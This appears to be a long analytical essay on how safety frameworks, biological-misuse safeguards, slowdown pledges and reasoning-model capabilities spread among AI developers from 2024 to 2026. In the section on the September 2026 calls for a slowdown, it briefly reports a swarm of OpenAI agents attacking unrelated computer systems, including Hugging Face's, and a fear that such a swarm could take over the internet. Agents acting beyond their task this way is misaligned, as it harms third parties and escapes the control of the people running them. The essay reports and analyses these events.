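If a deadline drives adoption, few companies should publish early, many should publish close to the date, and few should publish afterwards. This is what happened. Thirteen of the sixteen original signatories had no framework when they signed. Only one of them, Naver, published during the rest of 2024. Six of the remaining twelve published in the first three months of 2025. The other six had still not done so by December, and neither had MiniMax or 01.AI. (The six include IBM and Samsung, whose documents were of a different kind.)

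Imitation can also make adoptions bunch together. Perhaps five frameworks were enough to tip a few more companies, and each new one put more pressure on the rest. But companies that publish within days of one another can hardly have written their frameworks in response to each other's. The pressure should also have been strongest after March 2025, when there were twelve adopters instead of five, but publication stopped then. If each of the eight remaining signatories had had a 4% chance of publishing in any month, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one new framework by December. Those eight may be the companies that care least about what others do, so imitation could still have affected the ones that published, but it isn't needed to explain the timing.

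The early adopters were partly responsible for the deadline. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of the UK's approach to AI regulation, describes the Seoul commitments as drawing inspiration from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If those three had published nothing, the governments might have asked for something else or for nothing. So Anthropic probably made Amazon and Meta more likely to publish frameworks, but by giving governments an idea rather than by putting competitive pressure on them.

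In the threshold model, a push from governments raises the outside incentive, *h*, for everyone at once. Global feedback, *J*, would instead have kept drawing in the holdouts as the number of adopters grew. A single push can produce a large wave of adoption, but new adoption stops when the push ends.

### Who never published

Twenty companies voluntarily committed to publish safety frameworks by a deadline, but eight of them did not publish one. The deadline therefore explains the timing of publication much better than it explains which companies published.

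None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). If nationality made no difference, the chance that all three would be among the eight signatories without a framework would be about 5%. This is weak evidence that frameworks spread less easily to China. Developers may mostly imitate others in their own country, or Western governments and customers may ask for frameworks while Chinese ones don't. Both explanations fit the evidence equally well. The other five signatories without a framework are from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

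DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute notes that both companies, along with Zhipu, did sign Chinese safety commitments from a research institute under the country's industry ministry. The commitments include assessing how people could misuse AI in "frontier fields". One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers dismissed them as generic. Still, safety pledges seem to have spread more widely than published frameworks.

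### What the laws changed

Legal duty is a third possible explanation. If it were the cause, companies would publish at around the time a law takes effect, and the holdouts would be companies the law doesn't cover. Legal duty can't explain much of the first wave, because all twelve developers published before the EU finished its code and before California passed SB 53. Some may have been preparing for the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, but the Seoul deadline fits the dates better.

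The effect of the laws is easier to see in the second documents that some developers have published. Anthropic added a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect. OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to show how its practices align with "emerging legal requirements". That was almost five months after SB 53 took effect, so the law's start date doesn't explain the timing, but its wording clearly influenced the contents.

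| Document | Date | Deaths or injuries that count as a catastrophe | Damage that counts as a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| xAI's Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | More than 50 | $1 billion |
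| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | More than 50 | $1 billion |

OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly both took their definition from the law, though someone who compared only the two companies' newest documents might conclude that OpenAI had copied Anthropic's.

The EU code requires developers to consider four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance documents both cover exactly these four. OpenAI's first framework had included persuasion, but in April 2025 the company dropped it from the risks it tracks. Its 2026 compliance document covers harmful manipulation, with a note that OpenAI's approach "remains exploratory" and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI would probably not have put it back on a list of risks to assess if the EU code hadn't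 required it.

The laws may eventually get some of the holdouts to publish, but not all. New York's law will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so a small start-up like Magic would not have to publish a framework. The EU code requires companies that sign it to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a company could have an unpublished framework, which a count of published frameworks would miss.

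Once a law requires a company to publish a safety framework, a new framework from that company will not be evidence that other developers influenced it. The laws could also discourage companies from making specific commitments, because California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Illinois will go further than the other states by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

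### Twelve frameworks with very different contents

So far, each developer has counted as either having a framework or not, however detailed or vague the framework is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

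The table sets these scores beside METR's checklist of nine elements, such as capability thresholds, protection against model theft, and conditions for halting development.

| Developer | First framework | Elements present, December 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | 9 of 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2023 | 9 of 9 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2024 | 9 of 9 | 20% |
| Magic | 2024 | 7 of 9 | 11% |
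| Naver | 2024 | 5 of 9 | 10% |
| G42 | 2025 | 9 of 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 2025 | 9 of 9 | 21% |
| Microsoft | 2025 | 9 of 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 2025 | 8 of 9 | 18% |
| xAI | 2025 | 6 of 9 | 16% |
| Nvidia | 2025 | 5 of 9 | 16% |
| Cohere | 2025 | 4 of 9 | 8% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since those other industries have had decades to develop their practices. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write G42's framework, which ranked third. The differences between companies are still informative, with the first three developers to publish averaging 29% and the nine that came later averaging 16%. The later companies may have mainly wanted to be able to say they had a framework. The gap may also exist because the first three had more time to revise theirs before the scoring, and more safety staff to do it.

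A company that adopted the best version of each provision in use among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. Some of the gap is in areas where copying looks fairly easy. Anthropic scores 75% for having a senior executive responsible for risk, while the median is zero. Seven of the twelve score zero for involving internal auditors. If developers had closely studied each other's frameworks and copied the best provisions, the scores should be much closer to 54%. The general idea of a framework spread, and perhaps its outline, but not the provisions that would give someone inside the company the power to say no.

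Counting every developer with a framework can also create a jump that mostly disappears under a stricter definition. The number of developers with any framework rose from five at the end of 2024 to twelve in March 2025, then stayed there. The number whose frameworks had all nine of METR's elements was three in 2024, five in March 2025 and six in December.

The simple count, which stayed at twelve, also missed changes after March. According to the two versions of METR's checklist, Cohere added safeguards for deployed models, xAI added conditions for halting deployment, and Nvidia added conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, but all four still count as adopters.

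Even a detailed score covers only what a company has written down. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a document describing a model's tests and risks). The company's draft framework also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyber capabilities, and the final framework, released in August, no longer contained them. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company can also do more than it promises, and outsiders can't identify those companies without independent audits.

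The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) tries to distinguish between signing the commitments, publishing a framework and carrying it out. Of the five companies it covers with published frameworks, it lists two as having substantially carried them out, one as still in the process, and two as unclear. The two highest ratings rely on the companies' own survey answers.

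Fitting a threshold model to this record requires data on what each developer adopted and when. Publishing a safety framework is easy to date and costs little, while halting development of a profitable AI model is expensive. A yes-or-no adoption variable creates a serious problem because it combines the two and uses the publication date for both.

### Safeguards against biological misuse

In mid-2025, three developers put one part of their frameworks into practice within about ten weeks of each other.

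| Developer | First model with the stronger safeguards | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent, followed by GPT-5 in August | July 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 |

All three gave much the same reason. Their tests before release could not rule out that the model might help someone create a biological weapon (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). The new protections included tighter security, limits on use, and real-time monitoring. Anthropic's included classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

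Anthropic's move doesn't appear to have triggered the other two. OpenAI and Google each added safeguards when releasing a new model that they had tested themselves. If they had been reacting to Anthropic, they might have added safeguards to models that their own tests didn't flag, or to models already on sale. OpenAI had also warned, before Anthropic acted, that systems like deep research, its tool for writing long research reports, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. METR was already quoting this warning in March 2025. From the warning, a reader could have predicted that one of OpenAI's next few models would need stronger safeguards, without knowing anything about Anthropic.

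The common cause is that several companies' models were becoming good at biology at about the same time. This alone would not have been enough, because a company also needs a rule for how to respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes frameworks as typically consisting of if-then commitments, in which the developer will take certain measures if a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks set very similar conditions. Anthropic's applied to a model that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make such weapons, and OpenAI's to one that could help anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". With similar rules and similar models, the two companies would have acted at similar times even if neither was watching the other in 2025. Any imitation probably happened earlier, when they were writing the rules.

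Developers without such rules provide a rough comparison. Bengio and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If so, some open-weight models had probably reached the level of Claude Opus 4 by mid-2026. Yet the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Mistral failing grades for risk assessment, because they had published little or nothing about tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers of capable models seem to add safeguards only if they also test for the danger and have decided in advance what to do about it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a developer can't force people who download a model to keep its classifiers on.

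Influence may still have played some part in 2025, because Anthropic found that the biology tests couldn't show whether the risk was high or low. When the evidence is this unclear, a rival's decision can matter a lot. After Anthropic acted because it couldn't rule out a high risk, OpenAI would have looked careless if it had released a similar model and used the same uncertainty to justify not acting. OpenAI's 2026 document describes the same cautious approach, although this doesn't show where the company got it.

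Anthropic also says that some other companies have since introduced classifiers like its own. Its researchers had published their method in early 2025, so other developers could have learned from Anthropic how to build the safeguard, even if they needed it because of their own test results.

Internal records of when OpenAI and Google started work on their safeguards would help settle the question. OpenAI's release came eight weeks after Anthropic's, which seems too short a time to design, build and test a new system for screening requests about biology. OpenAI had most likely started before Anthropic's announcement, though it could have decided in those eight weeks how cautiously to use what it had built.

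## The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

Public statements can spread much faster than safeguards because nobody has to build anything first. Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace of AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times and quotes the statements.

| Time (US Eastern) | Speaker | Position | Referred to |
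|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Developers must slow the improvement of AI capabilities | An OpenAI security incident, among other things |
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | Amodei's essay |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We need to pace the frontier" | Amodei |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but the details need work | Amodei's essay |

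Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

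Amodei's plan had three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Pacing did not mean halting training, and Amodei thought US companies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

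The other three leaders differed widely in how much of this they agreed to. Musk wrote three words, and Hassabis endorsed the general direction. Altman went furthest, calling the evaluators a "great idea" and promising that OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). All four leaders endorsed a slower pace, but only two committed to having evaluators.

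### The case for a cascade

The day looks much like a cascade. The companies rarely agree and had been racing one another for years, but one leader published an essay and the other three had backed it by the evening. Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, according to Berkowitz, although he did sign the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause.

Coincidence can't explain the timing. If the other three had each picked a random moment in the next 90 days to endorse a slowdown, the chance of all three doing so in the first nine hours would be about one in 14 million.

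All three replies mention Amodei or his essay, and none of them, as quoted, mentions another reply. Each of the three leaders who replied may therefore have needed only one example, which would make this simple contagion. Granovetter's method, applied to the order of the statements, would instead give the four leaders thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Hassabis might have been waiting to see what Altman did, but he didn't say so.

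Musk's reply is probably the best evidence of influence. He was the first to respond, and press reports of earlier private safety talks name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not SpaceXAI. However, his reply was only three words of agreement and did not commit him to anything.

### What came before the essay

Amodei had already published essays raising concerns about AI before 12 September. In January he warned that superhuman AI could do "civilization-level damage" without fast intervention, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. But Amodei says he became convinced of the need to slow down only in the few months before September, so the earlier essays are an imperfect comparison.

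All four leaders had also seen the Hugging Face incident and the faster progress that summer, and they faced the same politicians. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session and act on AI. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. That would have given each leader a reason to speak up regardless of what the other companies did.

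Days before the essay, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a dire warning about AI. The warning was public and concerned the technology as a whole, so it could have affected every developer directly, not just Anthropic.

Altman had begun to change course before Amodei's essay came out. In an interview on Friday 11 September, he said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. The essay can't explain that decision unless Altman had seen a draft.

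Hassabis was the last of the four to speak on 12 September, but he had been the first to make a related proposal, in a July essay calling for a US-led body to set standards for AI. According to CNN's reporting, as relayed by Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that essay prompted the talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about such a body. Anyone who inferred thresholds only from the speaking order on 12 September would miss this and conclude that Hassabis was the most reluctant of the four.

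Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in mid-September that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

### How private talks can look like a jump

Suppose four chief executives start talking on 1 August. One is already willing to support a slowdown in public, and the talks convince one more each week. By 22 August all four are willing, but none has a reason to speak on any particular day. When one publishes an essay on 12 September, the other three endorse it within hours.

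In this example, private support rises steadily from one executive to four over three weeks, while public support jumps from none to four in a day. Nobody crosses a threshold on 12 September. The essay determines when the executives speak but not whether they agree. If it had appeared on 8 August, only one of the other three would have endorsed it.

The executives may still have influenced one another by changing each other's minds in August. But that influence would have been gradual, and the dates of their public statements would not show it. Those dates fit both explanations equally well, because rapid agreement would follow either a persuasive essay or one that everyone had been waiting for.

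The known talks don't fully match the example, because they concerned testing and a standards body, and no public evidence shows that the companies planned to call for a slowdown on the same day. The companies also had a reason to avoid such a plan, since competitors that agree to limit their output may break antitrust law. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Separate public statements carry less legal risk, so the executives may have coordinated through them instead.

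The events of the summer probably made all four leaders more willing to support a slowdown, and the essay gave them an occasion to say so. The talks would have made speaking publicly less risky for three of them, because they already had some idea of what their rivals thought. Only the participants could say how much each of these factors mattered.

### Meta and Nvidia sign a different promise

Meta and Nvidia did not join the calls for a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thought competition and legal liability already gave companies enough reason to make AI safe, according to *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026), a Korean article that draws on *Financial Times* reporting. He accepted independent evaluation but not a common pace or common rules for the whole industry. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells more chips when AI development speeds up, was wary of a uniform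 slowdown. Musk had agreed with Amodei about the pace but was wary of letting the big AI companies run a joint body.

Yet on 29 September both Meta and Nvidia signed a safety pledge at the White House, along with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It is known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its four points, as described by Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, are:

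1. internal controls that track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and stop it from launching cyberattacks
2. a dedicated team to run those controls
3. an external auditor to check that they work
4. an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and review the auditors' reports.

None of the four practices limits the pace of development. The companies that signed already followed several of them, and Zuckerberg had never objected to outside evaluation. So Meta and Nvidia could sign without changing any position they had stated two weeks earlier.

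Suppose companies rate possible promises from 0 for the weakest to 10 for the strictest. Four of the six would sign anything up to a 6, Meta would go no higher than 3, and Nvidia no higher than 2. Peer influence could raise Meta's and Nvidia's limits until all six would sign a 6. Alternatively, a host who wants six signatures could write a promise rated 2. Everyone signs in either case, so we have to look at the text rather than the number of signatures to tell which happened. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as one page long and deliberately light-touch, which fits the second case much better.

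A host can also help rivals make a promise that each would like to make, but not alone. In the earlier example where a safeguard is a strategic complement, the six developers could go from no adoption to full adoption in one step by committing together. But each has to believe that the others will keep their word, and the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", has no announced means of enforcement.

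Meta and Nvidia, then, seem to have been influenced mostly by the White House rather than by their peers. Signing pleased a president who opposed AI legislation, and it supported the case for letting the industry regulate itself. Neither benefit depended much on how many other companies signed. The September endorsements may still have had an indirect effect by adding to the pressure that led the White House to hold the meeting. Early safety frameworks similarly influenced the governments that drew up the Seoul commitments.

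Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. But David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers on AI, treated it as though it had already achieved its goal.

### From statements to conduct

On the night of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their favour. The suspicion had some basis. Anthropic spent $3.53 million lobbying the US government in the first half of 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, about twice as much.

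Anthropic carried out its one firm commitment. By 15 October it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and it was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. METR had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports, so this extended an existing arrangement.

METR's evaluators partly disagreed with Anthropic in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. They accepted that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

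Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative about that speed-up. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. The explanation is plausible, but it also lets a company use the danger of a race to justify telling the public less about its own part in that race.

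OpenAI had promised to follow Anthropic's example on evaluators, and by 15 September it was backing a bill in Congress that would require them at every frontier developer. OpenAI adopted the practice within days of Anthropic if a promise counts as adoption, but the September statements give no date for evaluators being at work inside the company. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a duty on companies to fix the problems testers find.

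The standards body is harder to count as a practice the companies had adopted, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had a name for it and a model to copy but were still planning it. The White House accord also promised regular meetings to establish "standards and best practices", which gave companies that disliked the three rivals' plan another place to discuss standards.

Release dates are a poor test of whether anyone slowed down. On 29 September, the day of the accord, OpenAI unveiled a large set of products, and a day later Google announced the restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon. But a model that comes out 18 days after a call for a slowdown almost certainly finished most of its training before the call. A company could slow its training sharply in September and still release finished models for months, so its release dates wouldn't show the slowdown. It could also test each model for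 longer before release while training the next one at full speed, and the later release dates would then suggest a slowdown in training that hadn't happened.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Anthropic also adopted a weaker version of that limit on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. It is delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

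If a developer trained a new frontier model every 90 days and all research stopped during the 14-day wait, each cycle would take 104 days and progress would be about 13% slower. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, it would be 40% to 50% slower. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks the offer is hopelessly inadequate, like slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Even over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors expected the offer to cost the company little. The six-week delay is more substantial, though OpenAI had already paused some of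 its own training for safety reasons.

Amodei also describes a way developers influence one another without meeting. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff makes some safeguards more attractive to rivals, even when competition for customers has the opposite effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise the practice because they think they should. Other companies would then overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

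The waiting period may be a better test of influence than the endorsements of 12 September. It has an exact length and a known date, and a developer that adopts it gives up some research time. If a rival introduced a similar wait before any law required one, and had no internal record of planning it before 30 November, Anthropic's example would be the most likely reason.

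## How new capabilities and technical standards spread between developers

Any developer could copy Anthropic's 14-day waiting period by deciding to, but copying a capability also requires being able to build it. Threshold models leave out this requirement. Everyone in Granovetter's crowd is able to riot, but a developer that wants to match a rival's model may still be unable to after a year of trying.

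To build a capability, a developer generally needs computing power, or compute, for the final training run and the experiments that precede it. It also needs engineers who know how to make the method work, and suitable data, such as mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. It helps to know that the capability is possible, since few companies will spend millions on an approach that may lead nowhere. A rival's announcement shows every developer at once that it is possible, but they still need the compute to build it.

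OpenAI's GPT-3 shows how long the rest could take. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, and Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replication, two years later. In a 2022 study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier examined the models that followed GPT-3 and concluded that lack of compute had held other developers back the most, followed by lack of engineering expertise. The delays have since become much shorter. Developers have far more compute and experienced staff than in 2020, and they can build on open-weight models or train on a rival model's answers.

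### Reasoning models

A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Developers make one by training a language model further, and it uses more compute for each answer. Bengio and colleagues describe both the further training and the extra compute as an increasingly important source of progress. OpenAI released the first such models in September 2024. The table lists the main releases that followed, with dates from the research group Epoch AI.

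| Date | Developer | Model | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview, o1-mini | 0 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | 19 |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI | Grok 3 | 23 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 |
| 6 March 2025 | Alibaba | QwQ-32B | 25 |
| 25 March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 |
| 10 June 2025 | Mistral | Magistral Small | 39 |
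| 13 June 2025 | MiniMax | M1 | 39 |

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google had also released early previews by the end of 2024, so their first public use came earlier than the table shows.

Five developers released a major reasoning model in the nine weeks from 20 January, but two of them, xAI and Anthropic, had almost certainly started theirs before R1 could set off a cascade. They released their models only four and five weeks after R1, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) takes three months as a plausible length for a new training run. R1 may still have hurried their releases. Mistral and MiniMax released theirs about 20 weeks after R1, so they had time to learn from it.

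In its announcement, OpenAI showed that the approach worked but kept most of the method secret. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after the first one did. It also cites a small academic team that came close, within seven months, to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team knew the general design but not the details, and its model scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

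Anthropic may have needed little more than the announcement to reproduce reasoning models. The Epoch AI article repeats hearsay that the company did so within about two weeks of it. If that is true, Anthropic then waited about five months to release one, so its place in the table is a poor guide to how quickly it learned to build them.

Some developers were already working on similar ideas. DeepSeek published GRPO, the training method it later used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. DeepSeek probably learned from the o1-preview announcement that its research was worth scaling up, and may have got ideas about how to do so, but it had already started the research.

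Papers mattered more for the developers that followed later. When DeepSeek released R1's weights, it also published a description of the training, so any developer could read how to build a reasoning model four months after OpenAI had released one without publishing its method.

Followers can also learn from a model's outputs. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so rivals could copy its answers but not the steps behind them, whereas R1 showed its steps. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models, a process loosely called distillation. One of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97%. On a difficult science test where guessing would score 25%, it scored 34% and R1 scored 72%. Distillation seems to pass on a narrow skill much better than broad knowledge. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax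 of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges.

Reasoning models therefore spread mostly by simple contagion and parallel work. One working example was enough to make them attractive, and nothing suggests that any developer waited until several rivals had one. The differences in timing are easier to explain by what each developer could build and when it chose to release it.

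R1 did influence one decision more directly. Baidu had been committed to keeping its models closed, but it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. A developer can choose to publish weights and can also stop doing so. Alibaba, which publishes many of its models, has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024.

### Compute as a limit

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of compute and know-how on how 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, scored on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For the best models, training compute explained 80–90% of performance. The compute used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements in methods shared across the field had only the effect of a 7.5-fold increase in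 compute.

They estimate that ten times as much compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. At that rate, if a leading developer's model scores 80%, the model of an equally efficient developer with a tenth of the compute will score about 64%. Many developers face a compute gap of that size. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI.

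Followers would catch up slowly if they only waited for shared methods to improve. At the rate of a 7.5-fold gain over about 20 months, a tenfold gain takes almost two years. Most followers are less than a year behind, so they must also be adding compute, improving their own methods or copying from the leaders.

The compute needed for modest capabilities falls much faster. For a score of 15% on the test, after correcting for guesses, it fell 50-fold among the ten major developers Mertens and colleagues examined, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers. More developers can then reach that level even if none of them influences another's decisions, just as falling prices could spread smartphones through a school without imitation. Since developers' budgets differ enormously, this kind of adoption would usually be gradual.

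The 80–90% figure may understate the importance of know-how at today's frontier. The data end just as most developers were releasing their first reasoning models, and the best model included is GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model. Epoch AI reports that since September 2024 the leading score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Compute alone seems unlikely to have caused that difference.

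Mertens and colleagues also count the use of larger "teacher" models as part of a developer's "secret sauce", so some of it could be distillation. Know-how varies a lot within each company. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, the most efficient tenth used compute at least 41 times as effectively as the least efficient tenth.

### How far behind the followers are

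A follower's lag is how long ago the leaders were at its current level. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months overall (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). The institute had estimated six to ten months at the start of 2025 (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The table compares these estimates with Epoch AI's, including the latest, from *Open-weight models*.

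| Comparison | Measured by | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, overall | Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Open-weight and closed models, overall | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Chinese and US models, overall | Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, overall | CAISI | April 2026 | 8 |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber | UK AI Security Institute | Start of 2025 | 6–10 |
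| Open-weight and closed models, cyber | UK AI Security Institute | August 2026 | 4–7 |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the lag is measured. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of four months is the time since the best closed model was last not clearly better than the best open-weight one. If the open-weight model must score higher, Epoch AI puts the lag at six months. The average gap in that period was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Models also come out every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. The commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that the lag differs depending on which of those two models is used for comparison.

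A percentage gap is even harder to interpret, because converting it into months requires knowing how quickly scores were rising. For example, Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the top US and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026).

The largest lag in the table is the 14 months it took for a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4, in May 2024. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after o1-preview and scored only about three points below the full version of o1. But o1 was easier to match than GPT-3 or GPT-4 had been, because adding reasoning required much less extra compute than the jumps to those models. The drop from GPT-3's two-year lag may therefore overstate how steadily followers are speeding up.

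Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, shows that how far behind a model appears depends on the test. In May, Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But it was still far behind on cyber exploits, so Amodei may well have been right. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was about six months behind overall, with a larger gap in the main training run and a smaller one in the training that follows. If so, it was furthest behind in the part of training that depends most on compute.

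Models can also catch up on scores before they catch up in usefulness. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly.

### Why catch-up slows as the gap closes

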